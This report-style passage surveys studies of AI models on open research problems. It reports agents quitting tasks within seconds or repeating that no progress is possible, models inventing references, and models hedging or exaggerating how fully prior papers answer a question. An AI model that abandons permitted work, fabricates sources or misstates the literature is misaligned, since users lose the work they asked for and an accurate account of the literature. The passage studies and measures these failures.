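A model that gives a single reply either attempts the problem or does not. An agent, a language model that works in a loop, running programs and reading the results, can also begin a proper attempt and stop too soon. Yao and colleagues measured this early stopping on 50 of their problems, 40 solved during 2026 and 10 still open. Each agent had three hours per problem, a computer on which it could test Lean proofs, and a prompt that stated the time limit. The problem files did not reveal which problems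 had been solved.

In the "native" runs, a session ended when the agent stopped. In the "continuation" runs, the software resumed the session whenever the agent stopped without a proof that passed a preliminary check. It sent the agent a message with the remaining time and suggestions for concrete work to try. The table shows the runs without access to outside sources. The times cover all 50 problems, while the solutions cover only the 40 solved ones.

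| Model | Median time before stopping, of 180 minutes | Solved, native | Solved, continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 1.7 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.1 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 180 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave up after a median of about 20 seconds. It left a Lean file in only 3 of its 50 native attempts, and GPT-6-luna left none. Given the median, at least 25 of Sonnet's attempts ended within about 20 seconds. Only 10 of the problems were open, so at least 15 of those attempts were at problems with a solution. Many of these sessions probably amount to non-attempts, though Yao and colleagues did not classify what the agents wrote when they stopped.

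Each model had one attempt per problem, so a change of one or two solutions in a single row could be chance. The pattern across rows is more convincing. The three models that had stopped within minutes went from 2 solutions to 13 when the software kept them going. The other four, which had already used a good part of their time, did not benefit and went from 7 to 6.

The extra solutions were probably to the easier problems. Across all the runs without live web access, the 53 solutions were to only eight problems, and 44 of them were to three problems that people had solved with short constructions. The suggestions in the resuming message may also have contributed, so the gain does not show the effect of extra time alone.

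Early stopping reduced the number of problems solved even more when the agents could search the live web, where most of the solutions were available. Claude Sonnet 5.5 again stopped after a median of 0.4 minutes and solved 6 problems, but it solved 24 when the software resumed its sessions. Resuming sessions raised GPT-6-luna's total from 4 to 16. Copying a published proof is not a discovery, but these results show that the agents still had useful work left when they stopped, and often they had not searched for a solution.

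An agent may still do no work after its session is resumed. Yao and colleagues ended an attempt as "stalled" after 20 consecutive rounds in which the agent used no tools. Without outside sources, 41 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 50 resumed attempts ended this way, after a median total time of about five minutes. Most of its stalled attempts consisted of repeated statements that no progress was possible.

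Long running times don't show that an agent made a good attempt. Qwen3.8-27B ran until the time limit in 46 of its 50 native attempts without outside sources, and solved nothing. Sessions can also end for technical reasons, such as the software errors and full disk that Yao and colleagues report. They also raised the limit on output length because two of the models often reasoned for longer than the software's default allowed. A record of early stopping should therefore include why each session ended as well as when.

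### Agents that stop exploring but keep working

An agent can also work for several days but drop the original question in the first few hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

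One question was how language models take on personas and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data has drifted from the data a model was built for. Neither has a single right answer that a proof could establish, so they were not open problems in the mathematical sense. But the agents faced the same choice as a model with an open problem, since nobody had told them how to answer the question or whether their approach would work.

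Both agents began with ambitious ideas, similar to the human researchers', but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. It had expected to show that traits trained into a model would carry over to new behaviour. It found no effect in an early test, so it made the absence of an effect its main finding and ran large experiments to confirm it on several models. The agent working on data drift tried a series of signals and found that none worked. About 40 hours ahead of its own schedule, it committed to a paper with a negative result, which it then took through ten rounds of automated review and revision.

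The original authors rejected both papers. One of them, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no usable signal existed, which Nguyen called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". It would be the same mistake to try six constructions of an odd covering system, fail with all of them, and announce that no such system exists. The agent's own automated reviewer had also written that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The agents tended to respond to such criticism by adding caveats instead of looking for a better signal.

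Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misreported results. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. This makes the behaviour hard to detect with any of the methods described so far. Counting phrases might turn up nothing, and a log of running times would show an agent working for six days. To detect it, someone has to compare the question in the final paper with the one the agent started from, and check how much evidence the agent had when it changed course.

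Two projects are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways, so the result does not seem to depend on one model or one piece of software.

### Why models stop

The simplest explanation is that a model recognises the problem as open and treats this as the answer. The 21 reference listings in the hand review fit this well, since they give "open" as the answer. It may also apply to the agents of Yao and colleagues, whose 50 problems include one version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Its solution appeared in September 2026, after the training data of several of the models ended. A model could still recognise this problem, one of the most famous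 in mathematics, after its name and status were removed from the file.

A study could test this explanation by giving models the same problems with and without a statement that they are open. Yao and colleagues removed each problem's status for every agent and report stopping times only for solved and open problems together, so their results cannot show whether agents stopped because they recognized a problem as open or because it was difficult.

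In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put short messages before a wide range of tasks, such as programming, summarising and creative writing. One message, which they call the futility manipulation, told the model that the task was "likely too difficult for you", that its effort would make no real difference, and that there was no point in trying hard. They compared the results with those for the same tasks without a message.

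The futility message had three effects. Models rated their motivation for the task lower on a scale from 0 to 100. When they could choose between two tasks, they strongly avoided the one with the message. When they had to do the task anyway, they wrote shorter answers, and an AI judge gave those answers lower marks for effort and overall performance. Another discouraging message, which called the task meaningless, had similar effects. Encouraging messages, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, raised the ratings but did not reliably improve the work. ("Motivation" here is a label for patterns in what the models wrote and chose. Nahum and colleagues do not claim that the models feel anything.)

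If one discouraging sentence can make a model write less, "this problem has been open since 1950" might do so too. The study therefore makes it plausible that discouraging wording contributes to non-attempts, but it does not show that it does. The futility message is close to an instruction not to try hard, and a model trained to follow instructions may simply comply, whereas a statement that a problem is open contains no such instruction. None of the reported tasks was an open problem, and the five models are old by now (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are the best known).

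The agents in Yao and colleagues' study all worked from the same task files, so wording cannot explain the differences between them. The agent software cannot explain them alone either, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B both ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and one stopped after 20 seconds while the other used the full three hours. The remaining explanation is the models themselves, including their training and default settings. Developers may have trained some models to hand back control quickly, which is sensible when a person is waiting for a reply but unhelpful when the task is to spend three hours on a proof. This is a guess, since Yao and colleagues did not vary the training.

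A poor sense of time may also contribute. The "abandon" phrases that Son and colleagues collected include "given the time" and "time constraints", although their plain prompt sets no deadline. Kirgis and colleagues saw something similar on a larger scale. Their agents could check their remaining time and money at any time, but still rushed the early exploration and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

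Kirgis and colleagues had seen this in trial runs and tried to prevent it. They told both agents not to start writing until they had explored for 48 hours, unless another AI agent judged the exploration sufficient. Both still settled on an approach far too early.

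## Checking the references a model offers

Most of the non-attempts that Son and colleagues found by hand were lists of references. Such a list can save a mathematician weeks of searching, but looking for papers that don't exist can waste an afternoon. Full attempts depend on references too, because a proof often borrows a lemma from another paper, and if the model invented that paper, the proof has a gap.

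Passing on an invented reference can also lead to penalties. The preprint site arXiv now bans authors for a year if their papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, according to Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University.

### Two ways to look for references

The quick way to look for references in a model's answer is to count words that usually accompany them. The phrase counter that Son and colleagues built has a third list for this, "cite", with 20 terms such as "paper", "textbook", "arxiv", "doi" and "wikipedia". Like the other two lists, it produces false matches, such as "doi" in "doing" and "article" in "particle". It also misses references that contain none of its terms, such as "by Theorem 2 of Balister et al. (2021)", and it cannot distinguish real papers from invented ones.

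The slower way has two stages. First, a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, reads the trace one block at a time, in blocks that end at line breaks. It copies word for word every mention of an outside source, such as a paper, a book, a website or a named author whose work the trace relies on. It is instructed to skip named theorems such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

In the second stage, a search agent running in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, checks the mentions one by one. It receives the problem, the mention and the surrounding block, plus more of the trace if the block is shorter than 200 characters. It must search the web, then answer "true" if the reference is probably fake and "false" otherwise. Splitting the work this way saves money because running a search agent over whole traces is expensive.

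Of the 720 traces on ResearchMath-14K, the word counter found a match in 482 (67 percent), and the extraction model found an apparent reference in 629 (87 percent). At least 147 traces therefore contained an apparent reference but none of the 20 terms.

The agent's instructions are lenient. It may answer "true" only if the mention is a specific reference and the search suggests that it is "likely fabricated, nonexistent, or materially mismatched". It must answer "false" for real sources, phrases that are not references, and unclear cases. Suppose a trace on the odd covering problem mentions "Halvorsen's 2019 paper *Entropy bounds for odd coverings*" (an invented example) and "a recent preprint on odd coverings". The agent should mark the first as fake. The second may not exist either, but it is too vague to check, so the agent should answer "false", which counts in the model's favour.

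The overall fake share of 17.6 percent is calculated from all the mentions the first stage extracted. If a third of those were not specific references, the share among the specific ones would be about 26 percent. Other features of the method push the figure up. "Materially mismatched" can cover a real paper with the wrong author attached, which is an error but not strictly a fabricated reference. Son and colleagues also describe no step for merging repeats, so a title that a model invents once and mentions ten times may count as ten fakes.

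They report no comparison with human checkers either. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) did compare a similar judge, which also looks up references on the web, with human checkers. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from answers to research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus 97 percent of the time on whether the reference was right, and 88 percent on whether the source supported the claim. A search agent seems able to judge well whether a reference exists, although this was a small test of a different system.

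Son and colleagues check only existence. If a trace cites a real paper for a theorem that the paper doesn't contain, the reference passes.

### Older and newer models

The eight open-weight models form four pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same family. None had internet access. The agent judged 3,492 of the 19,864 mentions in their traces to be fake. Fake mentions appeared in 54 percent of the traces, and those traces contained nine on average.

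Most of the references had invented titles and attributions. One trace credited someone called Neeman with "A remark on the unique factorization theorem", and another cited "On the probability that a random polynomial is stable". Both titles sound like real mathematics papers, so reading the trace carefully would not expose them.

| Older → newer model | Mentions per trace | Fakes per trace | Fake share |
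|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2% → 20.1% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2% → 14.7% |

The number of fake references per trace is the number of mentions multiplied by the fake share, so it can rise while the share falls. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model's fake share was about a third lower, but it made 61 percent more mentions, and the number of fakes per trace went from 4.5 to 4.8. The share would have had to drop below 13.8 percent for the number to fall. With 90 clustered traces per model, the increase is too small to mean much, so it is safest to say the number stayed about the same.

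The newer model is more useful to a mathematician looking for leads, because its traces contain about 28 mentions that passed the check, compared with 16 for the older model. But someone who needs every reference to be right still has to find and remove about five fakes, now from a longer list.

In the smaller Qwen pair, the share of citations that were fake hardly changed, and the number of fakes rose more than fivefold only because the model cited more. DeepSeek got worse on both measures, and its fakes per trace rose more than twentyfold. The share for Kimi K2 is a rough estimate because it is based on only about ten fakes in total.

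Pooling the models hides most of this variation. The fake share rose steeply in two of the pairs and fell clearly in only one, but the pooled share was slightly lower for the four newer models (17 percent) than for the four older ones (19 percent). The older group's share is high because Qwen3 235B, which had the highest share of all eight models, made 60 percent of that group's mentions. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 made more than half of all the mentions in the study, so the overall share of 17.6 percent describes those two better than it describes the other six.

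All these numbers come from reasoning traces, where a model may recall a title, doubt it, and leave it out of the final answer. A user who reads only the answer may therefore encounter fewer fake references, although Son and colleagues describe the fakes as ones that a user encounters.

### Citations on easier problems

The models rarely cited anything when they worked on school competition problems. The table gives the share of traces with at least one match on the "cite" list:

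| Questions | Traces with a "cite" term |
|---|---|
| ResearchMath-14K (mostly open problems) | 66.9% |
| Soohak (graduate and research level) | 64.4% |
| Leipzig Tier-4 (research level) | 64.0% |
| HLE-Verified (difficult expert questions) | 37.8% |
| AIME (school competition problems) | 10.0% |

How often models cite references seems to depend much more on a question's academic level than on whether anyone has answered it. The questions in Soohak and Leipzig Tier-4 all have known answers, and the models cited references there almost as often as on open problems. The change from older to newer models fits this pattern, since the share of traces with a match rose by 30 to 80 percentage points on the three research-level collections and barely changed on AIME.

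Son and colleagues ran the search agent only on ResearchMath-14K, so they cannot say whether a reference on an open problem is more likely to be fake than one on a solved research problem. Another experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests why research topics in general are risky. They asked models short questions about obscure artworks and little-cited papers, and about made-up ones. The models gave false answers more often about the obscure items than about the made-up ones, which they more often declined to answer about. Fan and colleagues suspect that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure paper, enough to prompt a guess but not enough to get the details right. Much of the literature on open problems is obscure in this sense.

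### Did search training teach the habit?

Son and colleagues suggest that the newer models learned to cite from training with search tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for good results, which makes the behaviour that produced them more likely. Developers now often give the model a search engine during this training and reward it for basing its claims on sources it finds. The model learns that an authoritative answer mentions papers, books and web pages. Without the search engine, it still writes such answers but makes up the sources.

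The hypothesis fits the increase in all four pairs. Because the increase appears in three model families, Son and colleagues think it unlikely that one unusual training set caused it. But they say their study does not separate search training from the other differences between generations, such as size, training data and the rest of the training recipe.

Evidence from other studies supports parts of it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to associate certain wording with searching. When mathematics problems contained such wording, the agents ran searches they did not need, and the rate rose by up to 39.2 percent. Adding a reward based on whether a tool was necessary removed the effect. So a search habit can spread to mathematics, but these agents had a working search tool and overused it rather than inventing papers. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or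 to Abstain*, argue that the usual training of search agents rewards correct answers without penalising made-up ones when a search finds nothing. That would explain why training fails to discourage fabrication, though their experiments concern answers to factual questions, not references.

Training for reasoning may be enough by itself to make a model invent references. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model was trained only on school mathematics problems, without tools. As its mathematics improved, it became more likely to call nonexistent tools when no suitable tool was available. The paper's explanation is that such training teaches a model to "fill in the gaps with plausible but unsupported content". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the effect appears even when a prompt merely switches a model's reasoning on. Inventing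 a tool is different from inventing a paper, but if the same tendency causes both, search training is not needed to explain the fake references.

Son and colleagues count mentions per trace, not per thousand words, so longer traces could also account for part of the increase. Fan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 cited 46 percent more distinct sources on legal questions at high reasoning effort than at low effort, while its rate of unsupported claims hardly changed. Since the model and its training were the same at both settings, more reasoning alone can add many references, but it is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold increase like Kimi's.

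Kimi K2 doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Its developers released it in 2025 with a technical report subtitled "Open agentic intelligence", so they evidently meant it to use tools, yet it cited the least of the eight models. Its training may have included little searching, but nobody outside the company can easily check.

To test this properly, someone would have to train two copies of one model identically, except that only one could use a search engine, and then give both the same open problems without tools. Until then, search training is a reasonable guess at what explains the number of citations. It explains the share of fake citations less well, because that share rose in two pairs, stayed level in one and fell in another.

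### Models that can search

Many people now use models that can look up a paper before citing it. Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search on questions drawn from the abstracts of research papers, and told them to cite a source for every factual claim. Search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is unusually direct because the same models answered the same kind of question both ways, but the questions were not open problems and both models are about a year old.

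Models with search still invent some references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten systems with search gave as sources. It counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses were invented, though this could include real pages that had gone offline without being archived.

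Rao and colleagues report that "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7 percent of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8 percent for models that search once. But the study included only two such agents, and nearly three quarters of their addresses came from Google's, which invented 13.3 percent. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 percent, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems had. Google's agent gave 113 addresses per question and OpenAI's gave 41, so the average report contained about 15 invented addresses from Google's agent and between one and two from OpenAI's.

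Models' references may be more reliable in mathematics than in most other fields. In a second set of questions, 4.0 percent of the web addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in mathematics did not work, its lowest rate in any field, compared with 17.4 percent in medicine. Still, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* found that the model, despite having web search, cited several mathematical papers that did not exist or did not contain the stated results.

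The remaining invented references are fairly easy to remove, because software can check whether a web address or a paper exists. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, and to below 1 percent for the other two. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. Tay tested 100 references from academic search services such as Elicit and Consensus, and found that these services almost never invent a paper, because ordinary code checks every citation against an index. Google DeepMind (2026) says that its mathematics agent, Aletheia, uses web search to prevent spurious citations, but gives no error rate.

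The finding that more than half of traces contain a fake therefore should not be applied to models that can search. Their rate is probably much lower, and lower still if software checks the references, but none of these studies measured it on open problems. (For models without search, a different prompt also helps.)

### From a real paper to a usable theorem

Search did much less to ensure that sources supported the claims. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, search reduced the share of claims that the cited source did not support from 73.8 to 51.6 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9 to 29.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. One cause was that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers exist mainly as PDFs. Claude may have done better partly because it cited more encyclopedia articles, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

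A real but unsuitable source damages a proof as much as an invented one. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), a citation check confirmed 16 of the 22 references in eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none of the proofs reached a correct answer. *Re²Math* (2026) asked models to find a published theorem that would fill a given step in a research proof. The models often found real sources, but the best model's theorem was valid for the step in only 7.0 percent of cases.

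An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, a system of AI agents for proving open problems, built a stricter check after finding that strong models, including GPT-5.5, often misquoted or invented theorems. For every citation, a separate agent has to confirm five things:

- The web address works.
- The title and authors match.
- The cited statement appears at the stated place in the source.
- The proof quotes the statement exactly.
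- The proof applies it correctly, with all its conditions satisfied.

The method of Son and colleagues covers roughly the first two items on the list. So does the rule in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide that tells AI agents never to write a citation from memory and to confirm the exact title, full author list, year, venue and identifier. The last item is the hardest. A proof could quote the theorem of Balister and colleagues word for word, with the right authors and page, and still fail by applying it to moduli that are not square-free.

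An and colleagues removed parts of their system to see what would go wrong. Without the citation check, one attempt based a key step on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. The notes were real, but readers had no way to check them.

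## Testing whether a model says plainly that a question is open

A model can cite real papers, quote them correctly, and still mislead the reader about how much of a problem remains unsolved. For example, if someone asks whether the odd covering problem is still open, a model might reply that it technically is, but that Balister and colleagues have largely settled it. Their theorem is correct but covers only square-free moduli, and a reader who trusts the reply may drop a problem that is far from solved.

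*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) measured how often models fail to say plainly that a question is open when they can correctly judge that it is.

### Two answers from the same model

The main test uses 40 questions from highly rated papers accepted at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. None of the papers had a public version before July 2026, so the models could not have seen them in training. Reviewers had accepted the papers as new, which is good evidence that the questions had been open, though reviewers can miss earlier work. One question was whether a language model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share.

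Each model first received an ordinary request from someone about to start a project who wanted to know whether the question had already been studied. The model could search for papers from before the conference deadline, but the search left out the paper that answers the question. In a fresh session, the same model received the papers it had found and had to say whether the question had been studied, yes or no, and estimate the probability that it had.

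Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then sorted the ordinary answers under three labels:

- "Studied" means that the answer describes the question as already studied.
- "Open" means that the answer describes the question as not yet studied, and its account of earlier work fits that.
- "Hedged" covers everything else, such as calling the question partly studied, or calling it open while describing related work as having done most of it.

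On the question about personal information, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol began its ordinary answer with "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When asked for a yes or no on the same evidence, it answered "no" and gave a 30 percent probability that the question had already been studied.

Zyskind calls the difference between the two kinds of answer the reporting gap, measured in percentage points:

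reporting gap = 100 × [Pr(judged unstudied) − Pr(answer says open)]

GPT-6-Astra judged 98 percent of the questions to be unstudied (39 of 40), but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers (3 of 40) earned the label "open". Its gap is therefore 100 × (0.98 − 0.08) = 90 points. All six systems had a gap of at least 30:

| System | Judged unstudied | Answer plainly open | Gap, own search | Gap, same papers for all |
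|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 | 65 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 | 45 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 | 42 |

The last column comes from a second run, in which every system received the abstracts of the papers Astra had found and none could search. Astra did better in this run, stating plainly that the question was open in 30 percent of its answers.

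With only 40 questions, the numbers are rough. The 95 percent interval for Astra's gap runs from 80 to 98 points. Models with equal gaps can also behave differently. Luna and Opus both have a gap of 30, but Opus wrongly judged nine of the questions to be studied, while Luna got them all right.

The label "open" is strict. Most of the hedged answers acknowledged that the question was open but did not get the label because of what they then said about earlier work. So the 8 percent does not mean that Astra hid the status of the other questions. A more lenient rule would give a smaller gap, and it is hard to decide which answers should qualify. The two AI labellers agreed on 87 percent of all the answers in the study, but on only 78 percent when the systems worked from shared papers. Another AI model settled the disagreements, so nobody knows how human readers would have labelled those answers.

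Models are much clearer about questions that already have an answer, if they are given the paper that contains it. When Zyskind supplied that paper, the six systems said plainly in 88 to 100 percent of their answers that the question had been studied. Without the paper, Astra said so plainly for only 45 percent of such questions.

### When a hedge is fair

A model is sometimes right to be cautious about calling a question open. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether something was missing from a record, and varied how much of the record the models could see. If the top 20 results of a keyword search contain no matching paper, the correct answer to whether one exists is "unknown", because only a complete index would justify "no". Models from three families often treated partial evidence as if it were complete.

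By this rule, a model that has run one literature search should write that it found no study answering the question, not that none exists. Forcing a yes or no answer hides this doubt. With the shared papers, Astra answered "no" for 95 percent of the questions, yet its estimates of the probability that a question had already been studied averaged 25 percent.

But doubt explains only part of the hedging. Zyskind used a larger set of constructed questions and picked out 210 cases in which a model had put the probability of prior study at 10 percent or less. In 127 of them, the same model's ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question. The 127 do not include answers that were only vague.

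Most of the constructed questions form what Zyskind calls ladders. A ladder starts with a question that a published paper answers. Other versions change one core part of that question (the task or setting, the method, the outcome or the study design), change two, or move the question to a distant field. Zyskind kept a changed version only if searches found no paper that answered it. The odd covering problem would make a natural ladder, since removing the word "square-free" from a solved question gives an open one.

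Zyskind used ladders to test what triggers a hedge. Each of 40 open questions came with four papers. One answered the original version of the question, and the other three only shared its topic. Zyskind then replaced the paper that answered the original version with another on the same topic and asked again. Across the six systems, the share of hedged answers fell from 61 to 33 percent. In the separate judgments, the share of questions judged open fell only from 97 to 91 percent.

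The average combines very different results for the two companies' systems. Hedging fell by about 50 points for each of OpenAI's systems. Among Anthropic's, it fell by 12 points for Sonnet and 5 for Fable, and rose by 2 for Opus. Zyskind suggests that Anthropic's systems remembered most of the missing papers. Of the answers that named the missing paper from memory, 81 percent included hedging, compared with 17 percent of the others. This is consistent with Zyskind's explanation, but the papers a model remembers may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how well known they are.

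Much of this hedging may be sensible, because a researcher should hear about a paper that has already answered nearly all of a question. Astra's score for saying plainly that a question is open fell by 80 points on questions that differed from the published question in one part, but by only 25 points on those that differed in two. The hedging misleads when the paper has done much less than the model's answer suggests, and checking that requires comparing the paper with the question.

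### Crediting a paper with too much

Zyskind graded coverage on a scale from 0 to 4. A paper gets 0 if it is unrelated to the question, 1 if it shares only the topic, 2 if it differs in several core parts, 3 if it differs in one, and 4 if it answers the question. Each cited paper received two grades, one for the coverage claimed in the model's answer and one from an independent check of the paper. A claimed grade of 3 or 4 counts as a near-match claim, which is wrong if the independent grade is 2 or lower.

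On the 40 conference questions, 34 of 43 near-match claims were wrong. On the ladders, such claims were mostly right when one part had changed and mostly wrong when the difference was larger. Of the 138 errors on the more distant ladder questions, 109 concerned the paper from which Zyskind had built the question. When that paper differed from the question in several parts, the models still called it a near match 48 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for other papers that differed as much. The models seem to pick one paper as the closest and then exaggerate how close it is.

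The systems usually noticed the error when they had to check the paper separately, nearly always with its full text. They rejected 120 of the 138 wrong claims on the more distant ladder questions and 31 of the 34 on the conference questions. They also kept 230 of 245 correct claims on questions with one changed part, so they were not simply rejecting everything. The independent grader was GPT-6-Astra, one of the systems under test. Leaving out Astra's own answers made little difference, since the other systems still rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims on the conference questions. But the "wrong" labels are still one model's opinion, and Zyskind doesn't report that any person checked them.

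Studies of other kinds of question have found similar overstatement. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the web citations of 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time. More searching made this worse, with GPT-5.4's share of supported claims falling from 79 to 17 percent as the limit on its tool calls rose from 2 to 150. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40 to 80 percent in the systems it audited.

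Models also overgeneralize when they have only one paper to describe. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated broader conclusions than the originals, even when they were prompted to be accurate.

### More capable models hedge more

Zyskind also gave the same 120 questions, with the same papers, to 22 models ranging from Llama 3.1 70B to the six systems above. Models that scored higher on a public capability index judged the status of questions more accurately, with a rank correlation of +0.65 (+1 would mean the two rankings match exactly). They also had larger reporting gaps, with a correlation of +0.81.

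Part of this could be an artefact of the formula. A model has to recognise open questions before it can fail to report them, and some older models wrongly judged so many of them to be studied that their gaps were negative. But on the conference questions, more capable models also gave a smaller share of answers that plainly said the question was open, with a correlation of −0.75. Among the 16 current models alone, the correlation between capability and the gap was weaker, at +0.59, with an interval from +0.07 to +0.89.

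Why this happens is unclear. More capable models remember more papers, which could give them more to hedge about, but the correlation hardly changed when Zyskind controlled for the number of remembered papers.

### Getting the judgment into the answer

Since the models usually judge correctly, Zyskind tried building the answers from their judgments. A fixed template gives the yes or no first, then uses the model's own check of the closest paper to explain what that paper leaves unanswered, and lists the other papers as related work. With this template, the share of answers stating plainly that the question was open rose from 8 to 95 percent for Astra on the conference questions, and from 52 to 92 percent across the six systems using the shared papers.

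The improvement is large but partly automatic, because the template copies the model's judgment, even when it is wrong. Opus and Fable reached only 85 and 82 percent with the shared papers, because they had wrongly judged that the remaining questions had already been studied.

Asking the model to state its judgment first helped much less than the template, raising the share of answers that plainly said the question was open from 52 to 63 percent. The opening sentence agreed with the model's separate judgment 91 percent of the time, but the account of earlier work that followed still made the question sound partly answered. The template works better because it also replaces the exaggerated description of the closest paper.

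Rewording the question works nearly as well as the template, and anyone can try it. For 30 open questions from the constructed set, Zyskind asked which published studies had addressed the question and what they had found. The share of answers that said plainly that the question was open rose from 3 to 80 percent for Astra and from 47 to 90 percent for Sonnet. With the template, the shares were 83 and 93 percent.

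The worst wording tested was "Is this research question novel?", which produced gaps of 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. Novelty is a matter of degree, so the question invites a qualified answer. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) found in *Think-Probe-Respond* that models grading the novelty of research ideas on a five-point scale mostly chose the middle grades, even when their reasoning supported a higher or lower one. Zyskind found that such grades barely distinguished studied questions from open ones, but that the models' estimates of how likely a question was to have been studied distinguished them well.

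Separate judgments can also be easily swayed. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges which of two research ideas was more novel. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Whether a study exists is a more definite question than which idea is more novel, and Zyskind's six systems answered it correctly for 89 to 99 percent of the constructed questions. Still, anyone who relies on a separate judgment should ask for it in more than one wording.

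It is uncertain how much harm the hedging does. Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and advise whether to pursue the project. They advised explaining how the project differs from earlier work 23 percent of the time after an answer that plainly called the question open, and 84 percent of the time after other answers. But that is often sensible advice, and only one of 240 answers led a reader to recommend dropping the project. Rebuilding the answers barely changed the overall advice of one pair of AI readers (from 52 to 49 percent) but had a larger effect on another pair (from 70 to 39 percent). Human researchers might react differently, for example by giving up sooner.

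### From research questions to unsolved problems

Most of Zyskind's questions concern machine learning, where a question is often open because nobody has yet run the experiment. In mathematics, though, a question can be heavily studied and still open. Mathematicians have studied the odd covering problem since 1950, so a model asked whether it has "been studied" should say yes. To find out whether the problem is open, the user has to ask whether anyone has solved it.

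The coverage scale does not transfer well either. The square-free theorem differs from the odd covering problem in one condition, so it would probably score a 3. But the theorem does not rule out odd covering systems in which some modulus is not square-free, and those are the only ones that could still exist.

The models also had to describe the literature rather than solve problems. A model that hedges when asked about the status of a question might still make a full attempt when asked for a proof, or claim a proof it does not have. The gap therefore cannot predict how often a model will decline to attempt a proof.

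In older work that put unanswered questions to models directly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the leading models of the time struggled to abstain on every category of question except those with no known answer. This fits Zyskind's finding that models recognise open questions. But Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, so their result does not separate a plain statement that a question is open from a vague one.

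### Looking for the judgment inside the model

Zyskind compares two written answers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) looks for a similar mismatch in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The paper uses probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from those numbers.

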